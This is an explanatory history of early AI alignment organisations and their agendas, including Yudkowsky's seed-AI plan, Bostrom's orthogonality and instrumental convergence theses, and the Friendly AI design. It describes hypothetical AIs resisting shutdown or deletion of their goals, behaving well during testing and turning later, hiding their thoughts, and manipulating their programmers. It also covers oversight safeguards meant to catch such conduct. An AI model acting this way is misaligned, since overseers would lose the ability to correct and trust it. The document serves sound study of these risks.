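# The technical research agendas of the early AI alignment organisations, and how and why they changed

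## The organisations and the ideas their agendas rest on

AI alignment research tries to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers, or humanity at large, intend. The first people to work on the problem, in the years after 2000, studied how to make the goals of a hypothetical machine, more capable than any human at almost everything, match those of people. They worked in a few small organisations, each of which adopted a technical agenda, a research programme meant to produce a solution or a necessary part of one. Several of those agendas changed course, and some ended without the result their founders had hoped for.

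### The organisations

The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity now based in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but Yudkowsky reconsidered that aim within about three years. Between 2006 and 2012 the institute spent much of its effort on finding an audience. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning gave rise to the community blog LessWrong. It took its present name in 2013 and turned to foundational mathematics. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary compilation, reports that the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in a fund-raising drive in the winter of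 2005–06; a decade later the institute was receiving grants in the millions. It no longer expects alignment research to succeed in time. Its president, Nate Soares, has called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026).

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University came to AI alignment through philosophy. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation. In its first years it spent more time on the ethics of human enhancement than on AI. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, traces the change to a book Bostrom began in 2009 on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2011 and 2012, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong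 and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers. Funding followed the book's success, including £13.3 million in 2018 from the foundation Open Philanthropy, but FHI never spent a large part of that grant. The university's Philosophy Faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, then declined to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg, who worked at FHI, blames the Faculty's bureaucracy for FHI's decline and admits that his history is not unbiased.

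The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) started within mainstream computer science. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard university textbook on AI, opened it at UC Berkeley in 2016 with collaborators there, at Cornell and at Michigan. Open Philanthropy made the founding grant partly to gain respectability for safety work. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), its staff wrote that they hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety work within the wider field of machine learning. They gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation among the foundation's advisers. By 2022 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (CHAI, 2022). Open Philanthropy had by then given it more than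 $17.1 million, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The centre remains active and invited about 250 people to its 2026 workshop (CHAI, *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026).

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which launched in San Francisco at the end of 2015, both had staff working on technical safety by about 2016. These researchers worked alongside the people building some of the strongest systems of the day and could run experiments that a charity or a philosophy department could not. DeepMind's contact with FHI went back to at least January 2011, when, as Sandberg records, its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for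 theoretical research.

| Organisation | Began | Founders | Size or funding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI since 2013) | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | Timelines Wiki lists grants from Open Philanthropy of $500,000 (2016), $3.75 million (2017) and $7.7 million (2020) | Active, mainly in policy and public communication |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Sandberg gives three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years and about 40 staff at the peak | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
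| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Stuart Russell | Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years at the start | Active |
| DeepMind safety team | About 2016 | DeepMind staff | Part of the company | Safety research continues at Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI safety team | About 2016 | OpenAI staff | Part of the company | OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Paul Christiano | Small non-profit | Its evaluations group became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023; theoretical work continued |

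"Early" here means that a programme began before large language models, systems that learn to continue text people have written, came to dominate AI. In a conversation reported in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell said that from the late 1950s researchers had tried to create systems able to choose actions likely to serve their own interests, and that around 2020 the field began imitating human beings instead. The change was more gradual than this suggests, since OpenAI's safety researchers were already training language models on human judgements in 2019. But the date does mark a change in the kind of system that people planning safety research had in mind. In 2005 or 2014 they usually pictured an agent with an explicit goal, whereas by 2022 they were more likely to picture a very large network trained on human writing, whose goals,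 if it had any, nobody had written down.

ARC was founded after this cutoff, but it belongs with the others because Christiano continued his work from OpenAI there, on how people can supervise an AI doing work that they cannot check directly. Researchers call methods for this "scalable oversight".

### The shared ideas

Most of the early agendas described an AI as something that maximises a utility function. This is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. For every action *a* open to it, the agent adds up

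EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

over all the outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action and U(*o*) is the number the rule gives to the outcome. It then takes the action with the highest total, the expected utility. Suppose the function of a household robot gives 10 to a cup of tea, 4 to a cup of coffee and 0 to no drink at all. There is coffee in the kitchen. The shop sells only tea and is out of stock half the time. Staying in scores 4 and going out scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot goes out. If the shortest way to the shop runs through a neighbour's flower bed, the robot walks through the flower bed, because flowers have no number in its function. An instruction to mind the flowers would repair this case and leave every other omission in place, and nobody has a complete list of what people care about.

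How much an omission matters depends on how powerful the agent is and on how much time people have to notice. An intelligence explosion would affect both. This is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Suppose human researchers take twelve months to build an AI that does research twice as fast as they do. If the next doubling of speed needs the same amount of research and the AI does the work, it takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The series 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24, so in theory any number of doublings fits into two years. This result depends heavily on the assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each needs twice as much as the one before, every round lasts twelve months and progress is steady. If each needs three times as much, the rounds lengthen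 to 18 months and then 27. The Singularity Institute's founders expected something like the fast case and at first meant to bring it about with a seed AI, an AI built to repeatedly rewrite and improve its own design. Anyone who expects the fast case has a strong reason to want the goals right before the process starts, since there may be no time to fix them later.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. In his words, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." The thesis implies that no one can count on a machine becoming good just because it becomes intelligent enough. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends,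 and a search for good plans can serve any end. In his examples, an AI could be a superb planner and still only want to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only want to calculate the decimals of pi.

The thesis is narrower than many of its later users and critics have assumed. Bostrom makes a claim about which agents are possible and does not estimate how likely any of them is. He allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He adds that even someone who knew how to build the intelligence might find it hard to give it a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of human beings. He also claims in the same paper that an AI that calculates pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values, but this is a judgement about engineering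 and does not follow from the thesis.

Bostrom also does not deny that there are moral facts. Even if any fully rational being would grasp what is right and act on it, he argues, an agent could lack whatever faculty this requires and still be excellent at getting what it wants. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can plan as well as anyone. The argument works because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly, and a critic can fairly object that the definition assumes much of his conclusion. But this objection does little to remove the danger, because an agent's effect on the world comes from its skill at reaching goals, whether or not we call that skill intelligence.

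Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five such aims, which are to keep itself in existence, keep its final goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. A machine with a harmless-sounding goal may therefore still be dangerous. The pi machine, for example, could resist shutdown without fearing death, because it would recognise that it cannot calculate decimals without power. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008 under the name "basic drives", a term Bostrom thinks misleading because it suggests an inner urge.

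Limiting the goal does not obviously help. Bostrom considers an AI that maximises expected utility and whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. To put numbers on his example, suppose success counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The AI has made its paperclips and is 99% sure that all 32 meet the specification, so its expected utility is 0.99. Another round of inspection would raise this to 0.999, and a round with better instruments would raise it slightly further. The gains shrink quickly, but if using more resources does not lower its utility and no other action scores higher, the AI keeps testing and acquiring more equipment for the tests.

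Bostrom attaches further conditions. An agent among equally strong rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding, and an agent that wants others to trust it may gain by changing its own goals. His strongest conclusions concern an AI that no one can oppose. He also argues that good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence of good goals, because an AI with an alien goal might cooperate with people while that served its goal and turn on them once it expected to do better without them.

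How urgent any of this is depends on timelines, the field's word for estimates of when AI will match or exceed human abilities. In a recent example, Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports Russell as saying that the world is one to four years from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people in every relevant field. According to Hindustan Times, he also said that as an outsider he did not know where the leading edge was. Such estimates are uncertain, but researchers have to plan by them. A mathematical theory that needs thirty years of work is a sensible project for someone who expects such AI in fifty years, but of little use to someone who expects it in five.

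### What an agenda consists of

A technical agenda in this field has four parts: a picture of the future AI, a problem to solve, a method for solving it, and an account of how someone would use the result. CHAI's opening programme had all four. Russell and his colleagues pictured systems that approach or exceed human decision-making. They wanted to work out how people could keep control of such systems when human values are inconsistent and hard to write down. One of the methods Open Philanthropy listed in 2016 was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value from evidence of their behaviour, including text and video. CHAI aimed to reorient AI research as a whole, so that other people would use its results as the foundations for their own systems.

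A change in any one of the four parts can end an agenda, even when the other three still look sound. Systems that learn by imitating people may not fit the picture of an agent with an explicit utility function, in which case theorems about such agents may not apply to anything people are building. Researchers may decide that they have been solving the wrong problem. A method may produce too little. MIRI writes that by 2020 its leaders doubted that their existing research directions would produce useful results in time. A good result may also go unused. Sandberg reports that FHI's researchers came to think that even a technical solution might not be enough, because getting developers to adopt it was a separate set of problems, and they took up AI governance as well. Shorter timelines can undermine two parts at once, since they change which kind of AI researchers should picture and leave less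 time for anyone to put a result into practice.

FHI closed after losing its staff in a dispute over university administration, so its closure is not evidence for or against its members' AI research.

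## The first plan, to build a superintelligence that would find the right values itself

Between 1996 and 2000, Yudkowsky wanted people to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as quickly as they could. He expected it to work out the right values by itself. He still held most of this view when the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000.

Some of the evidence comes from the long web pages Yudkowsky published in those years and his posts to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would let them exceed ordinary human limits. The rest comes from essays he wrote in 2008 about why he had changed his mind, later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. The collection presents his history as an example of irrational belief, so it may make his younger self look more foolish than he was.

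### As fast as possible

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced a web page on the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of intelligence greater than human. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he gave readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" A commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find only a version of the page updated in 2000, so the announcement is better evidence than the page of what he thought in 1996.

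The technical side of the plan was a seed AI. In September 1998 Yudkowsky released a half-finished design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The contents list in his announcement, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (1998), includes modules for particular subjects, a shared model of the world and a capacity for the AI to reason about its own thinking. It also includes a "Prime Directive" against Asimov Laws, the fixed rules that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Soon afterwards, in *Re: AI Prime Directive*, Yudkowsky suggested a blunter wording, under which programmers should check the AI's reasoning about goals and make sure it knew it was fallible, but otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind".

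In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) placed the start of the intelligence explosion at what he called the Transcend Point, beyond which each gain in an AI's intelligence lets it improve its own code enough to keep the process going. He guessed that the main obstacle would be architecture, because an AI that did not understand its own overall design could tune its existing abilities but not invent new ones. His precedent was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which had found new strategies in games and circuit design but could not program itself to work in new fields.

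In June 1999, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building the AI. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that he first had to make sure there would be hardware to run it and programmers to write it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) laid out how to get both by a target date of 2010. He was in a hurry because he thought the AI had to come before nanotechnology, manufacturing at the scale of molecules, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.

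He argued that no single team had the resources to write a mind, so volunteers should develop the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may read and improve. Companies would then use it to write and debug ordinary programs. By his figures, information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that made software cheaper could support a whole industry, whose improvements would be added to the core. A non-profit institute would pay for the first prototype and, at the end, for the final project on rented supercomputers. He expected the institute to start with one or two developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. If regulation became too inconvenient, he thought the open-source project could move to Australia or even China.

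Much of this was obsolete within months. In a note added after the institute opened, Yudkowsky wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to build one with fewer resources, so the institute no longer planned to use open-source development and might not need an AI industry. The aim stayed the same. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an announcement he sent to the technology think-tank Foresight Institute, he gave the new charity's long-term purpose as directly implementing the Singularity.

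In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky recalled that he had wanted any superintelligence, built by any method that looked as if it might work, and had assumed that progress towards it was safe. His messages from the time were more cautious. In *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, from February 1999, he wrote that an AI that altered its goals wrongly could cause "unbounded catastrophe" (Yudkowsky, 1999). He thought the AI itself would see the risk and be careful until it was intelligent enough to stop making mistakes.

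### The moral argument

He was confident that the AI would be good because of his theory of goals. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, observed that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. He defined the meaning of life as a goal that justifies itself. He thought this goal would be the same for everyone, and that any mind that questioned all its goals would eventually look for it. He also thought a superintelligence would know if human lives had objective meaning, and if they had none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether it broke people up for spare atoms.

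Drawing on this message, his writings of 1998 and 1999 and his 2008 reconstruction in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one can set the argument out in six steps:

1. Either some goal has objective value, meaning value that does not depend on what anyone wants, or no goal has.
2. If no goal has objective value, all outcomes are equally good, so building a superintelligence loses nothing.
3. We can therefore plan as if some goal has objective value.
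4. People have failed to identify that goal, but a superintelligence could identify it.
5. A superintelligence that identified the goal would pursue it.
6. So the right thing to do is to build a superintelligence as soon as possible.

The third step is a calculation of expected value. Let *p* be the probability that some goal has objective value, and let V be how good an action is in that case. Then

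EV(build) = *p* × V(build) + (1 − *p*) × 0

EV(wait) = *p* × V(wait) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is zero in both lines, so the action with the higher V wins for any *p* above zero. With *p* = 0.1, V(build) = 10 and V(wait) = 0, building scores 1 and waiting scores 0. Yudkowsky could use the same reasoning to answer the objection that a superintelligence might kill everybody. Either killing everybody would be right, or nothing was right and the objection had no force.

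Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts the fifth step, because it allows for a superintelligence that knows what is right and does not care. It also contradicts Yudkowsky's 1996 claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind must look for a self-justifying goal. It leaves open whether objective values exist and whether a superintelligence could discover them. But without the fifth step the conclusion no longer follows, because objective values might exist and the machine might ignore them, in which case people would lose everything. Someone could defend a weaker version, in which a superintelligence would *probably* act on what it discovered, but that version requires an estimate of the probability and gives a reason to take precautions.

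In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Dan Fabulich (1999), another member of the list, objected to the second step. He pointed out that goals can matter to the people who have them even if those goals have no value to the universe. If an AI breaks him up for spare parts, he loses something he values, whether or not objective morality exists. If the example above includes a loss of 100 for the people concerned, building scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89. These figures assume that objective and personal value fit on one scale, which is debatable, but the objection requires only that the second term is not zero.

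Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, that his design no longer depended on objective morality. The AI would assume that one option in any choice was most correct, and Fabulich could add "to the AI" after "most correct" if he liked. This may rescue the design but gives up the moral argument, because an option that is most correct to the AI could be a disaster for Fabulich, who would then have no reason to support the project.

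The design had a related gap. In the message of February 1999, Yudkowsky described an AI that starts with no goals and considers whether some goal G has nonzero value or all goals have zero value. If all goals have zero value, every choice is equally good, so that possibility doesn't affect the AI's decision and it can act as if G exists. A general rule such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it" then gives the AI a first task, to think about G. A reader replying to a much later LessWrong post, *Real meaning of life has been found*, asks why a machine with no goals would do this calculation or care about the result. It would do so only if its programmers had built it to act on its conclusions about value, and a machine built that way already has something very like a goal.

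Bostrom had raised a more practical difficulty in the February exchange. If superintelligences would discover any objective morality and adopt it, he asked, why not give them respect for human rights to begin with? If Yudkowsky was right, the AI would correct its starting values, and if he was wrong, those values might save people's lives. Yudkowsky said he would accept this as an outcome of the debate, but he worried that built-in goals would conflict with the ones the AI reasoned its way to. Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined two AIs that redesign their own goal systems. One has an unexplained instruction to maximise joy and may discard it as a leftover of the old design. The other holds its goals for reasons, so it can work out the goals again afterwards. This is a good argument for explaining an AI's goals to it, but it works only if the reasons still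 motivate the AI after the redesign. Yudkowsky also admitted that until that day he had wrongly assumed that an AI would need a goal system well into the superintelligent stage.

### The change of mind

In the summer of 2000 Yudkowsky still thought that anyone who understood the argument would want the same superintelligence. He recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he was unsettled by the thought that some people might prefer an AI that did not kill them, even if life had no meaning. They would then have a reason to back a rival project, a conflict of interest that the argument was supposed to rule out. He thought especially of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and presumably wanted to live whether or not life had meaning. So he began to ask how a programmer could give an AI a fallback morality to use if it found no objective one.

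A message from September 2000 confirms the date of this change. In *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals "in the event that there is no 'meaning of life'", which he had not believed two years earlier. He also said he would write a page on Friendly AI, the institute's term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. The message doesn't mention Atkins, so that part of the story relies on memory. The page was meant to supplement the design in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but by April 2001 it was 740 kilobytes long, against 360 for the rest of that document (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). A revised version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), described how to design a benevolent AI.

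By his own account, the new work changed almost nothing in his strategy. He regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that his moral theory was wrong, and he still meant the institute to start programming as soon as it had the money. Having that plan made it easier for him to give his old theory a 10% chance of being wrong, and later 20%, without feeling that the future was lost. In 2008 he thought this gradual retreat had been a mistake, because he never had to admit one large error and so never reconsidered the plans he had built on it. He also remembered giving up the open-source project while still believing in full sharing of information. The note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* is consistent with his giving up the project, but it is harder to reconcile with a belief in full sharing because it assigns the work to a private research team.

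The decisive change came from Yudkowsky's work on a science-fiction story. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled that in 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and treating the two as opposites. For the story, he then invented a physical effect that forces a particular outcome to happen, along with whatever earlier events the outcome requires. Human intelligence, natural selection and the invented effect all steer the future into a small part of what was possible, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. If someone gives a mind of this kind a different utility function, the same machinery steers towards a different future.

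With this in mind, Yudkowsky concluded that his old design would have wiped out humanity for nothing, by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. In 1998 he had predicted that an AI which became certain that all goals have zero value would become inactive. But until it reached that certainty, the AI would act as if G existed, and more computers and energy help with almost any G. If nothing in the design told it when it had found the right goal, it could go on collecting them indefinitely. This is instrumental convergence in an agent whose final goal is unspecified. His conclusion is an inference from a sketch, since nobody had written the AI, and he applies it only to the extent that the old design was coherent enough to do anything.

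Yudkowsky, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this realisation to late 2002. He decided that he was not ready to write code and had to stop until he knew how to do it safely. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied to the essay that solving Friendly AI would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to be first. Another reader answered that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

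Yudkowsky changed his mind about an argument, without any experiment or failed prototype to prompt him. The lack of an experiment would be a serious weakness if he were reporting how machines behave, but anyone can check the argument without knowing how he came to it. His account of how he changed his mind is less reliable. He wrote it about six years later, and he admits that others who were present had already corrected his memory and that he is unsure of the order of events or even the years. The messages of 1996 to 2001 support his account of the earlier stages, but there is little evidence to check his memory of late 2002. One commenter found a statement of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like research organisations to pursue human intelligence enhancement, but could not tell whether he had written it before or after the realisation.

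### Does the optimiser refute moral convergence?

Yudkowsky had claimed that any superintelligence would do what is right. An optimiser with an arbitrary utility function looks like a counterexample, because no step in its procedure requires it to check whether the outcomes it optimises for are good. If someone could build such a machine at a superhuman level, the claim is false.

His three examples do not show that anyone could. Natural selection produces effective designs without regard for morality, but it does not reason, so it is poor evidence about what a reasoning machine would conclude. The fictional device is not evidence. Human beings do reason, and they sometimes change their deepest aims after moral argument. The concept of an optimiser therefore removes the main reason to expect convergence, which was that intelligence by itself leads to goodness. It does not show how often the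 machines people build would converge, and it has no bearing on whether objective values exist.

A moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes, can argue that a superintelligence must recognise some reasons that do not depend on its desires. It has to believe what the evidence supports, whether or not it likes the conclusion, and the realist asks why moral reasons should be different. The answer is that bad beliefs spoil plans, so skill at reaching goals explains why a machine would respond to evidence, but it gives no similar reason to expect the machine to respond to morality. A machine that ignores evidence about the strength of steel will build bridges that fall down, whatever it wants them for, but it can ignore the suffering its bridges cause and still build excellent ones.

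Some philosophers start instead from the point, which Bostrom accepts, that human values are too complicated for a programmer to write down, so an AI with a complex final goal will have to learn it. Learning a final goal involves deciding what an instruction was for and which of two conflicting aims matters more. People do similar things when they reason about ethics, and a machine that did them extremely well might correct moral errors that its makers had missed. This is the strongest case for limiting the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns how people might build such a machine and does not depend on a special definition of intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had long defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, came to see a limitation in that definition. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he observes that a machine that turned every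 molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would count as intelligent under it, but changing the definition would not make that machine less capable.

The argument from learning has two limits. It does not cover simple goals, such as calculating decimals of pi, which a machine can be given without lengthy teaching. And a machine that learns its goals still needs a standard for learning them correctly, such as whose behaviour to study and how to settle conflicts between people. If the standard is to satisfy one dictator, better reasoning will make the machine better at satisfying the dictator. The realist has to add that careful reasoning would lead from any such standard to the same moral truths, as Yudkowsky had assumed in 1996. If the designers choose a good standard, the argument gives some reason to hope that a more intelligent machine would also be a better one, but they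 have to choose the standard before the machine can help them.

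## Friendly AI, or designing the goals of a self-improving machine

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as a contingency plan. It became his main plan after he gave up his moral theory, but he soon found it inadequate. In 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which changed what the AI was supposed to aim at. Neither proposal was a program that could be run. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a goal system in prose, with diagrams and small calculations, and the 2004 paper leaves out the technical side altogether.

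### Goals that the AI can doubt

In the 2001 design, Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being stupid, misinformed or confined, since a self-improving machine might overcome all of these limits. He also thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so the AI had to be able to correct errors in the goals they gave it and want to do so.

He called the system's final goal the supergoal. Everything else the AI pursues is a subgoal, which has value only because the AI predicts that it will lead to the supergoal. If an outcome A is worth 14.81 and an event E has an 83% chance of bringing A about, E is worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If the AI learns that E does not lead to A, E loses its value, so mistaken subgoals disappear as the AI's knowledge improves. For example, an AI that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire,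 but it will stop doing so once it learns that the belief is false.

An AI with a mistaken supergoal has a reason to resist correction. Suppose the AI has supergoals G1, G2 and G3, and the programmers want to delete G3. The AI predicts that if it allows this, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2, which satisfies two of its three present goals. If it prevents the deletion, its future self will pursue all three, so it does.

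Adding a higher goal of keeping the programmers satisfied with the goal system may not correct a badly specified goal. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. With the higher goal added, the AI accepts that he did not mean this. It then decides to rewire his brain, because that would make him more satisfied than any change to the goal system could.

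His own solution, which he called external reference semantics, was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoal. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, and what the programmers say as evidence about that thing. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly. The remaining doubt gives the AI a reason to keep consulting the programmers. In another of his examples, an AI choosing between two versions of Friendliness has a 90% chance of picking the right one if it asks the programmers, and a 50% chance if it does not. Researchers at CHAI later formalised this idea mathematically.

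An AI that attaches probabilities to its goals also needs something outside itself to determine what Friendliness is. Otherwise, its real goal becomes whatever event raises those probabilities, such as certain words arriving from the keyboard, and it could produce those words itself.

### One mistake, layer by layer

Suppose that a traffic-control AI is 90% sure that it is Friendly to send cars along the right-hand side of the road. In fact this does prevent accidents, but a programmer believes that driving on the left is safer, and she types that the right-hand side is unFriendly. Yudkowsky gives figures for how the AI should respond to a statement of this kind. They divide 100,000 possible worlds according to whether some action is Friendly and what the programmer says about it:

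| | She calls it Friendly | She calls it unFriendly | She does not comment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| It is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

The AI knows that she called it unFriendly, so it is in one of the 9,009 worlds in that column. She is right in 9,000 of them, so her one typed sentence has moved the AI from 90% confidence that driving on the right is good to 99.9% confidence that it is bad. The AI is easy to correct because it trusts her, but that trust also makes it accept her mistake almost completely. It will accept a correction later, but with external reference semantics alone, somebody has to notice that one is needed.

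In the next layer, shaper/anchor semantics, the AI learns why people make the judgements they do. A shaper is anything that produces or modifies a person's goals, such as the principle of moral equality or the habit of demanding a reason before treating two people differently. The programmer's statement came from a wish to prevent accidents and a false belief about roads. The AI adopts the wish, corrects the belief using the accident records, and sends the cars along the right. If the programmer objects but cannot explain why, the AI treats her objection as an anchor, a judgement whose causes it does not fully know. It assumes there may be a good reason and looks for one by questioning her or using what it knows about people.

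Now suppose she knew the facts and meant to approve of the right-hand side but typed the wrong word, so there is no false belief to correct. Causal validity semantics has the AI consider the whole chain of causes that gave it its goals, and treat the slip as interference between her intention and the result. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI typing the word "friendly" finds a stray q after the r and deletes it, because the q was not part of the plan. He put bugs, random changes in memory and badly designed goal systems in the same category, so the AI could use this method to repair its architecture as well as its stated goals.

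To do so, it must be able to identify which causes are legitimate. His rule was that an effect cannot be more valid than its causes, but he admitted the rule was flawed because it has no stopping point. The programmer's intentions also have causes, which trace back to natural selection, a process with no moral intention to pass on.

Trust in the programmers had a similar weakness, since most of the AI's evidence that they were reliable came from the programmers themselves. If the AI learns enough about human nature to assign a 0.2% probability to the programmers being badly deluded, nothing they type can raise its confidence in their statements above 99.8%. If it catches them in a lie about something basic, it may have to doubt everything they have told it. Yudkowsky therefore insisted that they tell it the truth, including about how sure they were.

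He expected the AI to judge changes to its own code as it judges subgoals, by whether they serve the supergoal, but he wanted extra protection while it rewrote itself. One safeguard was the ethical injunction, a rule that the AI keeps even when its reasoning seems to favour an exception. An important injunction would forbid the AI to hide its thoughts from the programmers. He also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would work through hypothetical cases, such as what would have happened if it had faced a problem that required uncertain goals while its own goals were still fixed.

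The most expensive safeguard was a flight recorder that would let the programmers reconstruct the AI's history. Yudkowsky doubted that the institute could afford one at first, so he suggested a subsystem that would write readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a log the AI could not alter. This would work only if a wish to conceal something appeared in the log, in a form people could recognise, before the AI could act on it.

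### Why he abandoned the design

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had his own theory of safe AI and persistently criticised the institute's. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without giving a rigorous standard for any of them. The definition of Friendliness also required the AI to analyse the minds of most human beings and separate what the whole species shares from what belongs to individuals. He argued that only a superintelligence could do this, so until the AI became one, it would learn under whatever values its owners chose.

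Yudkowsky replied within a day that the design was "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that exist in the world, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI can perform. He also agreed that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI.

He later judged the theory more harshly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that his younger self had not come close to getting it right on the first try, although he could see the beginnings of the new proposal in that attempt. In a June 2006 message to Hibbard, he said that he no longer held the 2001 ideas and accepted that people could fairly cite them as an example of what not to do.

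In the 2001 design, the AI was to treat its goals as estimates of Friendliness, but the description of Friendliness was too vague to put into code. CEV was meant to replace that description with a question that has a factual answer. Yudkowsky thought the hardest part of the work would be specifying the goal in a form that the AI could not satisfy by killing everyone. The goal would also have to stay stable while the AI modified itself.

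### Why not write down what is good?

Many people suggested a few moral principles for the institute to program into an AI. Yudkowsky objected that such principles make sense only to someone who already has human emotions and can fill in what they leave out. To show how much they leave out, he wrote human values as a sum of components from U₁ to U₂₄₅, a number he chose only for illustration, and imagined a programmer copying the first ten.

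Suppose safety is one of the ten and liberty is not. Plan X confines everybody and scores 10 for safety and 0 for liberty, while plan Y leaves them free and scores 9 for each. People would prefer Y, which totals 18 to X's 10. The AI compares only the safety scores and chooses X.

This argument, now usually called the complexity of value, claims that no short list captures what people care about, and that a powerful optimiser will give up any amount of a value missing from its list for a small gain in one that is on it. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. A machine that does not optimise very hard may leave the missing values largely alone. A list too long for anyone to write may also still be learnable from examples, which is why people now dispute whether language models refute the argument.

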